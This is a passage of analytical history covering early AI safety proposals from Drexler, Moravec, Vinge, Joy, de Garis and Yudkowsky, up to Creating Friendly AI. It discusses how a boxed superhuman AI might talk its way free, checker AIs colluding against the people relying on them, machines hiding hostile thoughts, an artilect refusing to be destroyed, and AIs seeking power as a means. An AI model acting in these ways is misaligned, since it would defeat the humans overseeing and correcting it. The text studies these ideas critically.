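Weld and Etzioni decided against giving the program a utility function, which ranks every outcome from worse to better, because finding the best plan may require examining every plan. Their program can stop at the first acceptable one, but it cannot make most trade-offs. They acknowledged that some goals require a degree of harm, as making an omelet requires breaking eggs, but their conditions did not specify how much harm a program should accept.

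The program also had to have all relevant information about the starting state, predict each action's effects exactly, and be the only cause of change. Weld and Etzioni called weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. The assumption that the program is the only cause of change matters most for the competition argument. If a thousand robot firms bid for farmland, the price of bread may rise beyond what people can pay, although no single bid makes anyone go hungry. A program that checks only the effects of its own actions could approve each bid as harmless.

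### Drexler's sealed laboratories and active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed safeguards that do not require every machine to be well behaved. Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of how to safely develop self-replicating machines of molecular size.

One proposal was the sealed assembler laboratory, in which researchers could build any microscopic device they liked but could not let it out. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* that the devices' small size makes them easier to contain. A few cubic microns would be a roomy laboratory for them. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times as thick as a device one micron across, like a wall more than ten kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could also burn the device up instantly.

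These walls would work well against replicators that have to eat or dig their way out. An intelligent machine is harder to contain, because people would build it for its answers, which have to leave the laboratory. Drexler thought people could still confine it, examine its output, and use the results safely.

Somebody then has to judge the results, which may be too complicated for people to follow. Drexler proposed having several independently built AI systems check one another's work. If each of three checkers misses a dangerous flaw 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. If they always miss the same flaws, the flaw will get through 10 percent of the time, as it would with a single checker. Systems whose designers had copied the same methods or trained them on the same examples would tend to make the same mistakes. Checkers that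 could communicate might also cooperate against the people relying on them.

Drexler proposed "active shields" against replicators already released into the environment. These automated defences, spread through the same environment, would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. They would have a considerable advantage over Asimov's laws because they would not depend on the goodwill of everyone who could build a replicator.

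The shields would have to be in place before the attack. At Drexler's rate of one doubling every 1,000 seconds, well-supplied replicators would multiply about twelvefold in an hour. Freitas's limits on heat and travel would slow them considerably, but defenders would still do best to act while the replicators were few. The shields are also powerful machines that would need reliable controls, and whoever ran them would have great power over everybody else. The proposal therefore partly replaces the problem of controlling replicators with the problem of controlling the shields and their operators.

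### Moravec's laws for robot firms

In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that people's main job in the twenty-first century would be to keep robot industries cooperative by passing laws requiring them to be "nice". He had already described in *The Age of Robots* how such laws might work.

Moravec expected each robot firm to have powerful modules for reasoning and much simpler ones that decided which outcomes were desirable. The law would control the simple modules. Instead of three laws, these modules might contain all of corporate law, with human rights provisions and weights for settling conflicts. A firm built this way would not want to cheat. It might still find "creative interpretations" of the law, so he thought the rules would need a period of adjustment.

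Moravec saw no injustice in denying robots the vote. He wrote that enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because people inherit needs that conflict with slavery, but an engineer can build a robot to enjoy serving. This is an answer to Wiener's comparison of machines to the clever Greek slave.

Unlike Asimov, Moravec planned for machines that broke the rules. "Police" clauses would require law-abiding firms to act together against an outlaw by refusing it services or, if necessary, by force. Anti-trust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown firms split up, so that no firm became too strong for the rest to control. Other clauses would limit the powers firms could sell to people, because a human with superhuman machinery could be as dangerous as a rogue robot.

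Taxes on robot firms would pay for a universal pension, which governments could introduce by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. The pension would protect people whom the firms had priced out of the market for food and land. Moravec also mentioned an alternative from the engineer James Albus, who wanted to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. People would receive part of the firms' growing profits as owners, as in Hanson's model, but they could sell their shares and be left with nothing.

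Competition between governments could weaken the pension. Moravec expected people to live in small self-governing "tribes", and a tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its firms elsewhere. He thought tribes would learn to make modest demands. But if tribes undercut each other to attract firms, tax revenue could fall below what people need to live on, unless the tribes agree on a minimum tax.

The scheme also depends on voters who can judge what the firms are doing. Moravec predicted that firms competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". A firm that could do this to customers could presumably do it to voters too, even if it did not intend to break the law.

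Moravec did not expect the laws to hold in space. Exes that had begun as companies would rarely deal with humans and would rewrite themselves without direction from voters, so the laws would gradually matter less to them. Exes that had begun as people would never have been subject to the laws, so he wanted to let people exceed human limits only if they gave up their legal rights and left Earth. To guard against both kinds, he proposed extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. The firms on Earth would then have to hold off machines that developed faster and had far more material and energy.

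### Vinge on confinement, rules and bans

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) repeated Good's argument and predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival "the Singularity", the point after which existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He also argued that Drexler's kind of confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

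Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only through a limited channel with jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He thought that over several years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, one minute for the jailers is nearly two years for the prisoner.

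This is a good argument against relying on people to spot a trick in advice they need. It is less convincing on how quickly the prisoner would escape. If the jailers read one message a day, the prisoner has 2,700 years to write each one but still sees only one reaction a day. Extra time to think doesn't directly reveal how the jailers will respond or what they are hiding. The jailers could also ask only for answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs, although this would make the prisoner much less useful.

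Vinge called a mind with human abilities but much greater speed "weakly superhuman". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would also differ in quality. A dog's mind running at great speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Similarly, even if an AI's jailers could predict a fast human-level mind, they might fail to predict a strongly superhuman one.

He objected on economic grounds to built-in rules such as Asimov's. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous machine. In this argument, buyers select among the machines, as in Butler's account of watches and clocks.

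The strength of this pressure depends on how much a safeguard hinders the program and who bears the harm without it. Weld and Etzioni's program only had to copy a file to tape before deleting it, and most users would accept the delay. A softbot that destroyed its owner's files would sell badly, and Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe. Vinge's argument is much stronger where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. A firm that gains from ruthless bidding for farmland does not suffer the resulting hunger, and its rivals may have to copy it or lose business.

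Vinge gave a similar reason why governments could not simply ban such machines. Every advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The Erewhonians could keep their ban because mountains cut them off from their rivals. Vinge believed progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He gave no historical case, and governments that terrified would have a strong reason to watch one another and enforce an agreement. A ban is more likely to fail if countries can break it secretly and gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices.

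Vinge's point about competition affects the safeguards in different ways. Asimov's laws and Weld and Etzioni's conditions restrain only the machines that contain them, so one developer who leaves them out can undo the protection. Moravec's police clauses and Drexler's shields are meant to deal with such a developer. They work only if the law-abiding machines are together stronger than the outlaw machine, which is plausible if abilities grow gradually and many firms are about equally advanced. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, the outlaw might overtake all of them before they could act. Good's proviso that the machine be docile would help only if a docile machine came before the outlaw.

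### Smarter humans and the Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge looked for a safer route in intelligence amplification, which meant using computers and networks to make people more intelligent. Superior minds might then treat ordinary people better because they had once been ordinary themselves. But an informal reviewer warned him that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Yudkowsky later made a similar point central to his proposal, and objected to relying on constraints at all.

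If nobody can control a superior mind, people depend on how it chooses to treat them. Vinge recalled a rule that Good had proposed for this situation, the "Meta-Golden Rule", and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find the source. A search found only related writings on "metalaw", about how people should behave towards extraterrestrials.

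The ordinary Golden Rule works well among equals partly because they can return favours, but humans might have nothing to offer a far superior machine. Under the Meta-Golden Rule, each being instead treats its inferiors well and hopes that its superiors will treat it well too. Good's ultraintelligent machine might have a reason to accept this rule, because it would soon be inferior to the successors it designed.

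Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, but said that most of his friends did not believe in it and that its benefit was hard to explain. One difficulty is that a being that knows it has no superior gains nothing by following the rule. The being just below it can therefore expect no benefit from following the rule either, and the same reasoning continues down to humans. The incentive is stronger if no being can be sure it has no superior, since a stronger one might always arrive. Even then, a machine that did not care about humans for their own sake would have reason to be kind to them only if a stronger being knew about it and rewarded it.

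Vinge thought that if people could follow the rule, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is. He also saw the different ways people use their power over other animals as a guide to what humans might expect after the Singularity.

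## Succession, relinquishment or a friendly Singularity: how the aims were put, 1988–2001

In 1993 Vinge asked whether people could avoid creating superhuman intelligence or, failing that, guide events so that they survived it. Some who shared his forecast did not think human survival mattered most. Moravec was content for robots to inherit the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the subject as a teenager, wanted to build a superhuman machine as fast as possible, and for a time he accepted that it might kill everyone. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, instead wanted researchers to give up work that could lead to such machines.

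### Moravec's heirs

Moravec chose the title *Mind Children* to express how people should regard the robots that displaced them. People would benefit from the robots' labour for a while, he wrote. Then the robots would leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while their aged parents would "silently fade away". He thought very little would be lost, because the robots could remember almost everything about people and would gain by doing so. In *Robot* he wrote that people ought to give their artificial offspring every advantage, and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

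The comparison with children works only if the robots inherit something that people value. Moravec thought they would, because the robots would start with all of human culture. But competition among them would preserve whatever helped them compete, which might not include music or affection. The comparison is also weak because people could die if robots outbid them for food, which rarely happens between parents and their children.

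Moravec suggested that people who did not want to fade away could become robots themselves. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans the outermost layer of a patient's brain and writes a program that behaves just like that layer. The patient stays awake and can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on a computer.

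Moravec held that a person is a pattern that can survive a change of material. The button does not show that he was right, because an accurate program would make the patient report no difference either way. Joy thought that people who moved into machines would probably lose their humanity in the process, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

### De Garis and the war over artilects

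The AI researcher Hugo de Garis was less sure that people should welcome their successors, which he called "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". In 1989 he compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about what splitting the atom would lead to. He expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species.

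De Garis thought nobody could guarantee that an artilect would stay friendly, because it would be able to change any part of itself, including the top-level structures by which it judges everything else. If it changed those, it would have no higher standard for judging whether the change was an improvement. Living things have the same problem, and their changes are tested by survival. De Garis thought artilects might also have to try changes at random and keep the ones that lasted. One such change might remove their sympathy for people, and if materials then ran short, they might decide to get rid of the inferior species that consumed the most. He therefore considered Asimov's laws useless for such machines.

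De Garis's argument applies natural selection to the design of a single machine. But the machine could judge a proposed change by the goals it already has. An artilect that cared about people would have a reason to reject any change that would make it stop caring. The argument is stronger where the artilect cannot predict what a change will do, which de Garis thought would often be the case.

De Garis also saw that the experiments would use up resources. An artilect does not age, and one that its makers regard as a failure may refuse to let them destroy it. Each experiment could then add another immortal consumer of resources. He thought the artilects would have to limit their experiments, accept death, or move out into space.

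De Garis expected people to divide into two camps and eventually go to war. "Cosmists" would want to let artilects evolve freely, and might call preventing the next stage of evolution a crime on a cosmic scale. "Terras" would want humans to remain dominant on Earth and would resist artilects at any cost. He thought a ban on artilects would require something like a world government, which he hoped for but did not expect in time. Without one, each military power would fear that its rivals were building smarter soldiers. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there, but the Terras might object that the artilects could come back.

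De Garis presented both sides' arguments without calling for an end to the research. He later headed a "Brain Builder Group" at a laboratory in Japan.

### Warwick's warning

Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a similar forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997) and plainly treated it as a disaster. He argued by analogy with human power over other animals, and described a 2050 in which machines rule and keep people as labourers. Butler had predicted that machines would treat their human livestock kindly, but Warwick saw no reason to expect kindness.

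Warwick's evidence was much more modest than his conclusion. The best-known robots from his laboratory were small wheeled machines that learned to avoid obstacles. His argument by analogy also leaves open why superior machines would use human labour if they could build machines that did the work better.

Warwick's own answer was to upgrade people. In 1998 a surgeon put a radio chip in his arm, which let computers in his building track him and open doors for him. *Wired* magazine put his plans on its cover in February 2000, and Joy pointed to that cover as an early sign of people merging with machines. Some AI researchers found Warwick embarrassing. When the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas lectures for young people in 2000, Simon Colton, who worked on computer creativity, complained that Warwick did not speak for the field.

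### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. By his own account, he thought of intelligent robots as science fiction until the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines and live almost for ever, gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

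A passage that Kurzweil had quoted there troubled Joy most. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines made better ones, until society became too complicated for people to run. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide, even though people had neither handed them power nor had it taken from them. Butler's professor had made much the same argument about steam engines. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but thought the reasoning had some merit.

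Joy then found Moravec's *Robot* and used it to support Kaczynski's argument. He called the Panama passage a "textbook dystopia" and did not check its natural history. It mattered more to his case that a leading roboticist calmly expected robots to replace people. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, who had designed supercomputers, was also calm. He told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which the professor in *Erewhon* had also heard from people he despised.

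Joy's own argument depends more on self-replication than on competition. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so that one could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, not the rare materials and large facilities needed to build nuclear weapons, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction. As for robots, he expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which is what doubling every 18 months for thirty years would produce. He thought it was "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species.

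Joy rejected two ways of living with the danger. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler's active shields might attack the biosphere they were meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge".

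Relinquishment would require scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath, refuse dangerous work, and report colleagues who did it, even if they suffered personally for it. Inspectors would need access to company laboratories and computer networks, which would mean less privacy and fewer trade secrets. Joy said that if he came to believe his own work on reliable software made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obliged to stop, and that he could imagine that day coming.

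He did not say which research had to end. A ban on releasing replicators outdoors would affect few researchers, but a ban on all work that might lead to an intelligent robot would cover much of computer science.

Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons would have taken an enormous effort to create, but others could have copied them easily, so the country was safer if they never existed. This is a good argument for giving up any technology that is hard to invent, easy to copy and of little use to its inventor. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993, but the Soviet Union signed the first and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biological weapons also had almost no commercial value, while Joy pointed out that companies were developing the new technologies for profit and that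 their peaceful and military uses were hard to separate. He thought verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible.

### What Joy's critics answered

Kurzweil acknowledged the danger. Joy quoted him as giving humanity "a better than even chance" of surviving, with the caveat that people had always called him an optimist. In his essay "Promise and Peril", Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields of research would require a totalitarian government and would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. But he supported relinquishment on a smaller scale, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists never to build a replicator that could survive in the natural environment.

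Kurzweil also pointed to computer viruses, which replicate themselves but have not destroyed the Internet, because programmers keep improving the defences. But Joy had already argued in his article that a computer virus at worst disables computers or a network, while a replicator could do damage in the physical world. Defences against viruses often arrive only after the first outbreak. That is usually soon enough for computers, but a similar delay might be too long to save a forest from a replicator.

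Joy's most thorough critics were John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused him of tunnel vision, because he had followed each technology forward as if nothing else would happen in the meantime. Forecasters had made this mistake before. A physicist predicted in 1940 that a uranium power plant the size of a typewriter would soon run a car, and in 1974 nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had only about 100.

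Thomas Malthus made the same mistake about replication. He expected the human population to keep doubling while food production grew by equal steps, which would have meant 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. In fact the population grew about sixfold and the food supply kept up, because farming improved and people in cities chose to have smaller families. Brown and Duguid added that exaggerated fears do harm, since Malthus's forecast helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor.

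Their best recent example was genetically modified food. Its spread looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years protests, boycotts and regulation had stopped or delayed many projects. One company earned less than $1 million by licensing a modified maize, StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions after the maize was found where it was not allowed. This shows that the public can slow a profitable technology it dislikes. It gives less reason to think the public could stop a replicator built in secret, which no customer has to accept, or robots whose services people are eager to buy.

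Brown and Duguid also questioned Joy's picture of replication, arguing that every replicator depends on its surroundings. An Australasian seaweed, for example, was overrunning the sea floor off France because it had found a good habitat with no predators. People, unlike the native seaweeds, can organize to change the conditions an invader needs, as they did when they adopted sanitation against disease. An artificial replicator would probably be fragile at first and need a carefully controlled environment, so its makers could control it through that environment.

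That reply works well against the fear of a laboratory accident, but less well against Moravec, whose robots would not be fragile and would depend on an industrial economy that people would be reluctant to shut down. The two critics answered him with a different argument: software agents were good at sorting data but bad at judgement and taste, so they would complement people. In ecological terms, the competition coefficient would stay low because people and machines would do different jobs. But this holds only while machines remain bad at what people do well. The two critics wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. Ordinary computer programs now hold long conversations and write software, which weakens that part of their reply.

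Brown and Duguid proposed inventing new institutions as an alternative to relinquishment. They thought Joy relied too much on individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work. Between 1900 and the First World War, Americans had responded to rapid industrial change by founding professional bodies, unions and charities and by passing new laws. The nuclear age had produced its own regulators. Brown and Duguid hoped that Joy's warning would help to make his predictions wrong.

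They also reported that robotics researchers at Humanoids 2000, a conference held at MIT, had rated the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and that their collective answer was zero. The question set no time limit, and although these researchers knew best how badly robots performed in 2000, that knowledge is not much help in judging what robots could ever do.

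### The Stanford panel

On 1 April 2000, soon after Joy's article appeared, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Moravec and Kurzweil had both recently published books predicting machines that would surpass people, and Hofstadter wanted experts to examine the idea seriously. The panellists were Moravec, Kurzweil, Joy, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the writer Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that evolve solutions to problems.

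Joy said that he held a minority position. Moravec, speaking after him, disagreed, saying that many people were apprehensive about the future, mainly because they feared change and did not know what they would become. He compared Joy's fear of individual terrorists to the worries Alfred Nobel might have had about dynamite. The recipe had spread everywhere and people had occasionally misused it, but society had developed ways to cope. Moravec expected that an engineered disease, if released, would do considerable damage, but that perhaps a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had worked on making it.

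Outnumbering the attacker helps only if enough defenders survive the first attack and have time to respond. But Moravec also suggested that people could escape the disease by becoming machines, which could not catch it.

Moravec put the chance of stopping these technologies through relinquishment at "essentially zero", because they needed no special materials, small groups could develop them, and a company that improved one process slightly would grow at its competitors' expense. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, when Japanese firms were winning: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." He expected people to sort through the new possibilities partly by trial and error.

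Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about how advanced machine intelligence would be built. Kurzweil expected engineers to study the human brain and copy it. Moravec still forecast that robots would improve gradually, beginning with a vacuum cleaner that could map a house by itself. He estimated that the computers then available to such a robot were about as powerful as a guppy's nervous system.

Merkle's work was relevant to Joy's fear of replicators. Brown and Duguid quote Merkle as writing that it was hard enough to design a machine that could replicate in a controlled environment, let alone one as adaptable as living things.

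### Yudkowsky's hurry

Most of the people who wanted to bring about the Singularity met on the Extropians' mailing list, where Hanson had criticized Moravec. At 17, Yudkowsky announced an essay there called "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told readers that discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

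Yudkowsky was at first sure that superintelligent beings, which he called Powers, would be ethical and would therefore let people survive and join them. Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he still believed that Powers would be ethical, but no longer thought that they would necessarily spare people. They might take humans apart for their atoms simply because it was efficient. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". Moravec had hoped for much the same outcome, but he had expected humans to retire first.

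Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication would hardly change whether the probability of these dark outcomes was 0 percent or 90 percent. He explained why the next day, in an argument with another subscriber, who signed himself den Otter. Yudkowsky thought the world was so unstable that the only possible outcomes were a Singularity or a war fought with nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. He also thought that trying to control the Singularity would make matters worse, because builders could make an AI keep their aims only by driving it insane and shielding it from the truth.

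Den Otter wanted to make humans superintelligent step by step, without AI. Yudkowsky replied that each round of brain improvements would take at least ten years, that the improved humans would then build AIs anyway, and that he trusted humans even less than AIs.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky published a plan and a set of principles. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and if possible by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would exterminate humanity first. Volunteers would develop the basic design openly, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would join because the AI could find errors in programs and make software cheaper to write. The AI would eventually improve itself beyond human intelligence and decide what to do next. By 2010 nobody had built such an AI, and there had been no nanotechnological war.

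Under the plan, supporters would also fight any regulation of AI, or evade it if they lost. Yudkowsky thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China. He believed it would be safest if few people outside technical circles heard about the Singularity, though he doubted this was possible.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) made a moral case for creating superintelligence quickly. He wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might permanently end death, poverty and cruelty. His four grandparents were all alive, and he did not want them to die. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He again accepted the worst case, which he called a "Shiva-Singularity" after the Hindu god of destruction. Even if superintelligence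 was certain to exterminate humanity, he wrote, dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

Joy and Yudkowsky agreed that nanotechnology might destroy all life. Joy wanted to give up both nanotechnology and intelligent robots. Yudkowsky opposed suppressing either one, though he expected nanotechnology to cause a worldwide war. He compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He argued that bans in democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that people who feared AI could use the same laws against it.

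Both men also used the atomic bomb as an example. Yudkowsky argued that the Allies might have handed victory to Hitler if they had refused to develop it. Joy pointed out that the work continued after Germany surrendered, largely because it had built so much momentum. Yudkowsky's example supports the point that a country that fears a rival has a reason to start such work, and Joy's that the people doing it may not stop when the reason disappears.

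### The Singularity Institute and the turn to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's plan called for a nonprofit to pay for all this. He founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organization's later name, dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute soon dropped the idea of open development. According to a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, a private team would now design the seed AI, because Yudkowsky had come to think that this would take fewer resources.

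In September 2000 Yudkowsky set out to write a short supplement on how to make such an AI friendly. He announced the result on the Extropians' list the following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). It had grown to more than twice the length of the technical work it was meant to supplement. He was now explaining in detail how the designers of a seed AI could affect what it would want, although in 1998 he had told den Otter that he could not command the future even with a complete seed AI in front of him.

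Yudkowsky's moral views had changed less completely. In that April's revision of his principles, he recalled that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical". He wrote that Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, but did not know whether that implied kindness to humans.

The change matters because Yudkowsky's earlier case for haste assumed that builders could not affect the outcome. If they can, delay may be justified. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 110 million people would die during a two-year delay. The world had about 6 billion people, so on his hopeful assumption that a good Singularity would end death, the delay would save lives overall if it raised the chance of a good outcome by about 2 percentage points. This counts only people already alive and leaves out his other reason for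 hurrying, the risk of a nanotechnological war in the meantime.

The institute still meant to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute was studying both seed AI and Friendly AI and had begun promoting Friendly AI to other projects, but that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introduction for general readers, the institute defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

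The Singularity Institute also published guidelines for other AI developers, modelled on the Foresight Institute's rules for nanotechnology. The Foresight rules, which were voluntary, forbade replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment and discouraged designs that could evolve. Brown and Duguid trace the approach to the safety rules that the National Institutes of Health wrote for genetic engineering. The Singularity Institute's guidelines recommended features that developers should build into an AI before it was capable enough to need them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), published on 15 June, explained the reasoning behind the recommendations.

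Nobody could enforce these guidelines, and the institute did not want governments to try. In the table of contents he posted to the list, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside selective support for projects. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that it was a fundamental error to overlook the importance of politics in making AI safe. Voluntary rules have the same weakness that Vinge saw in built-in ones, because a developer who ignores them may finish first.

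The work attracted some attention outside the mailing lists. Wired News reported on it in April 2001 under the headline "Making HAL Your Pal", a reference to the murderous computer in the film *2001*, and Kurzweil's website republished the introduction in May. Yudkowsky printed praise from Drexler and from Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company and called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Both were already sympathetic to the idea of a Singularity, so we can infer little from their praise about what the AI researchers who had voted zero at MIT would have thought.

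## Creating Friendly AI and its rejection of the Darwinian premise, 2001

De Garis expected artilects to turn against people if materials ran short, and Moravec expected robots to outbid people for the necessities of life. Both assumed that machines would compete much as living things do. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that people make this assumption because natural selection produced every mind they have ever met. He thought a designed mind would compete with people only if its goals gave it a reason to.

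Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans about the real world and however far its intelligence later exceeds theirs. A safeguard therefore could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. Designers also had to assume that nobody could contain the AI by force, so they could not rely on Drexler's sealed laboratory.

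Yudkowsky explained this caution with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will cross it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted AI designers to think like the engineer and assume that the AI could become superintelligent within weeks or hours, build its own nanotechnology, and hide any hostile thoughts it had. He also wanted them to assume that they would make fundamental philosophical mistakes.

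To cope with those mistakes, he divided the work into three problems. "Content" is getting a particular decision right, "acquisition" is making an AI that can learn what is right, and "structure" is making one that wants to learn it. He worked mostly on structure, because an AI that wanted to learn could correct its programmers' errors about content.

### Selfishness as a product of selection

Yudkowsky explained the origin of selfishness with an imaginary blob of chemicals in a primordial sea. A chance mutation makes the blob's membrane twitch, so it swims at random. Some of its descendants reach uncrowded water, find more food and soon outnumber the blobs that stay still. A later mutation turns the swimmers away from water hotter than 83 degrees Fahrenheit. The remaining blobs behave more and more as if they wanted to survive, although no blob has ever wanted to.

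Selection works mainly on individuals, so the instincts it builds serve the individual, along with some relatives and allies. People's goals therefore share a structure in which each person puts themselves at the centre. A designed mind has no ancestors shaped by selection, and Yudkowsky imagined that if someone pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. An older AI would understand a question about its own welfare but would not find that welfare a persuasive reason to act. It would look after its own parts the way people look after a useful computer.

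Yudkowsky held that a self-centred goal system is "something that's added, not something that's taken away", so designers only had to leave it out. If selfishness came with intelligence, they would have to suppress it, and he agreed that nobody could keep a selfish, self-modifying mind enslaved. He also warned designers not to try copying human selfishness. Other instincts limit it in humans, but an AI with its own value as its only goal would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

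He explained self-serving beliefs in the same way. Suppose four equally able people want to be chief of a tribe. One admits that he wants the privileges, one makes no special claims, one lies about her abilities, and one sincerely overestimates his. The last can make the grandest promises without risking being caught in a lie, so he attracts the most supporters. Over many generations, selection favours people who sincerely overestimate themselves. He argued that an AI without that history would be no more likely to bias its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a random tadpole.

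This is a strong argument that intelligence does not require selfishness, but it is weaker as a forecast, because Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's goals or teach them deliberately. Developers of today's large language models instead train them on enormous amounts of human writing, in which people fear death, guard their property and resent insults. A model can pick up some of this behaviour without anyone intending it to.

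### Why an AI might not hit back

People who accept that an AI would start without human instincts may still expect it to acquire them because they are useful. Yudkowsky answered with the example of someone punching an AI in the nose. When a human is punched, their blood races and their fists clench before they think. A very young AI might notice only that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. A slightly older one might ask whether the punch had been necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

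To think of retaliating, the AI would have to see that the attacker meant to do damage, and that the target was the AI as a whole and not, say, its memory chips. It might then compare the attacker to an opponent in chess, for whom every gain is the other side's loss. Finally, it would have to realize that people hit less often when they expect to be hit back.

Yudkowsky reported that people kept telling him an AI that worked out the reasons for retaliating would then turn retaliation into an instinct, since instincts are faster. He replied that people need instincts because brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, which leaves no time to reason in a fight. A computer taking two billion steps a second can go through the reasons again each time and lose perhaps a millisecond. An instinct would also make the AI hit back even when this defeated its other goals. Judging the change by the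 goals it already has, the AI would see a tiny gain in speed and possibly enormous harm to those goals, so it would keep deciding case by case whether to retaliate.

He did not want a Friendly AI to retaliate against anybody. He chose retaliation as an example because it was easy to explain, and he meant the reasoning to cover any behaviour that people expect a machine to adopt because it is useful and then come to want for its own sake.

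The reasoning works well for grudges, which are only occasionally useful, but it is less reassuring about resources that help with almost any task, such as electricity or computing power. An AI that wanted power only as a means would give it up once it stopped being useful. If power always remained useful, others would be no better off than if the AI had wanted it for its own sake.

### Whether selfish machines would win anyway

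Yudkowsky rejected the argument, made by some thinkers, that a society of AIs with competing interests would outperform a society of Friendly AIs with shared goals, as capitalist countries had outperformed communist ones. He thought it mistook a limitation of selfish creatures for a strength. Markets work well for people because selfish creatures will cooperate only if each of them gains. Friendly AIs could also trade with one another, or send resources to whichever AI used them best, if that served their common goal. They could also use other arrangements, including ones that selfish agents would refuse.

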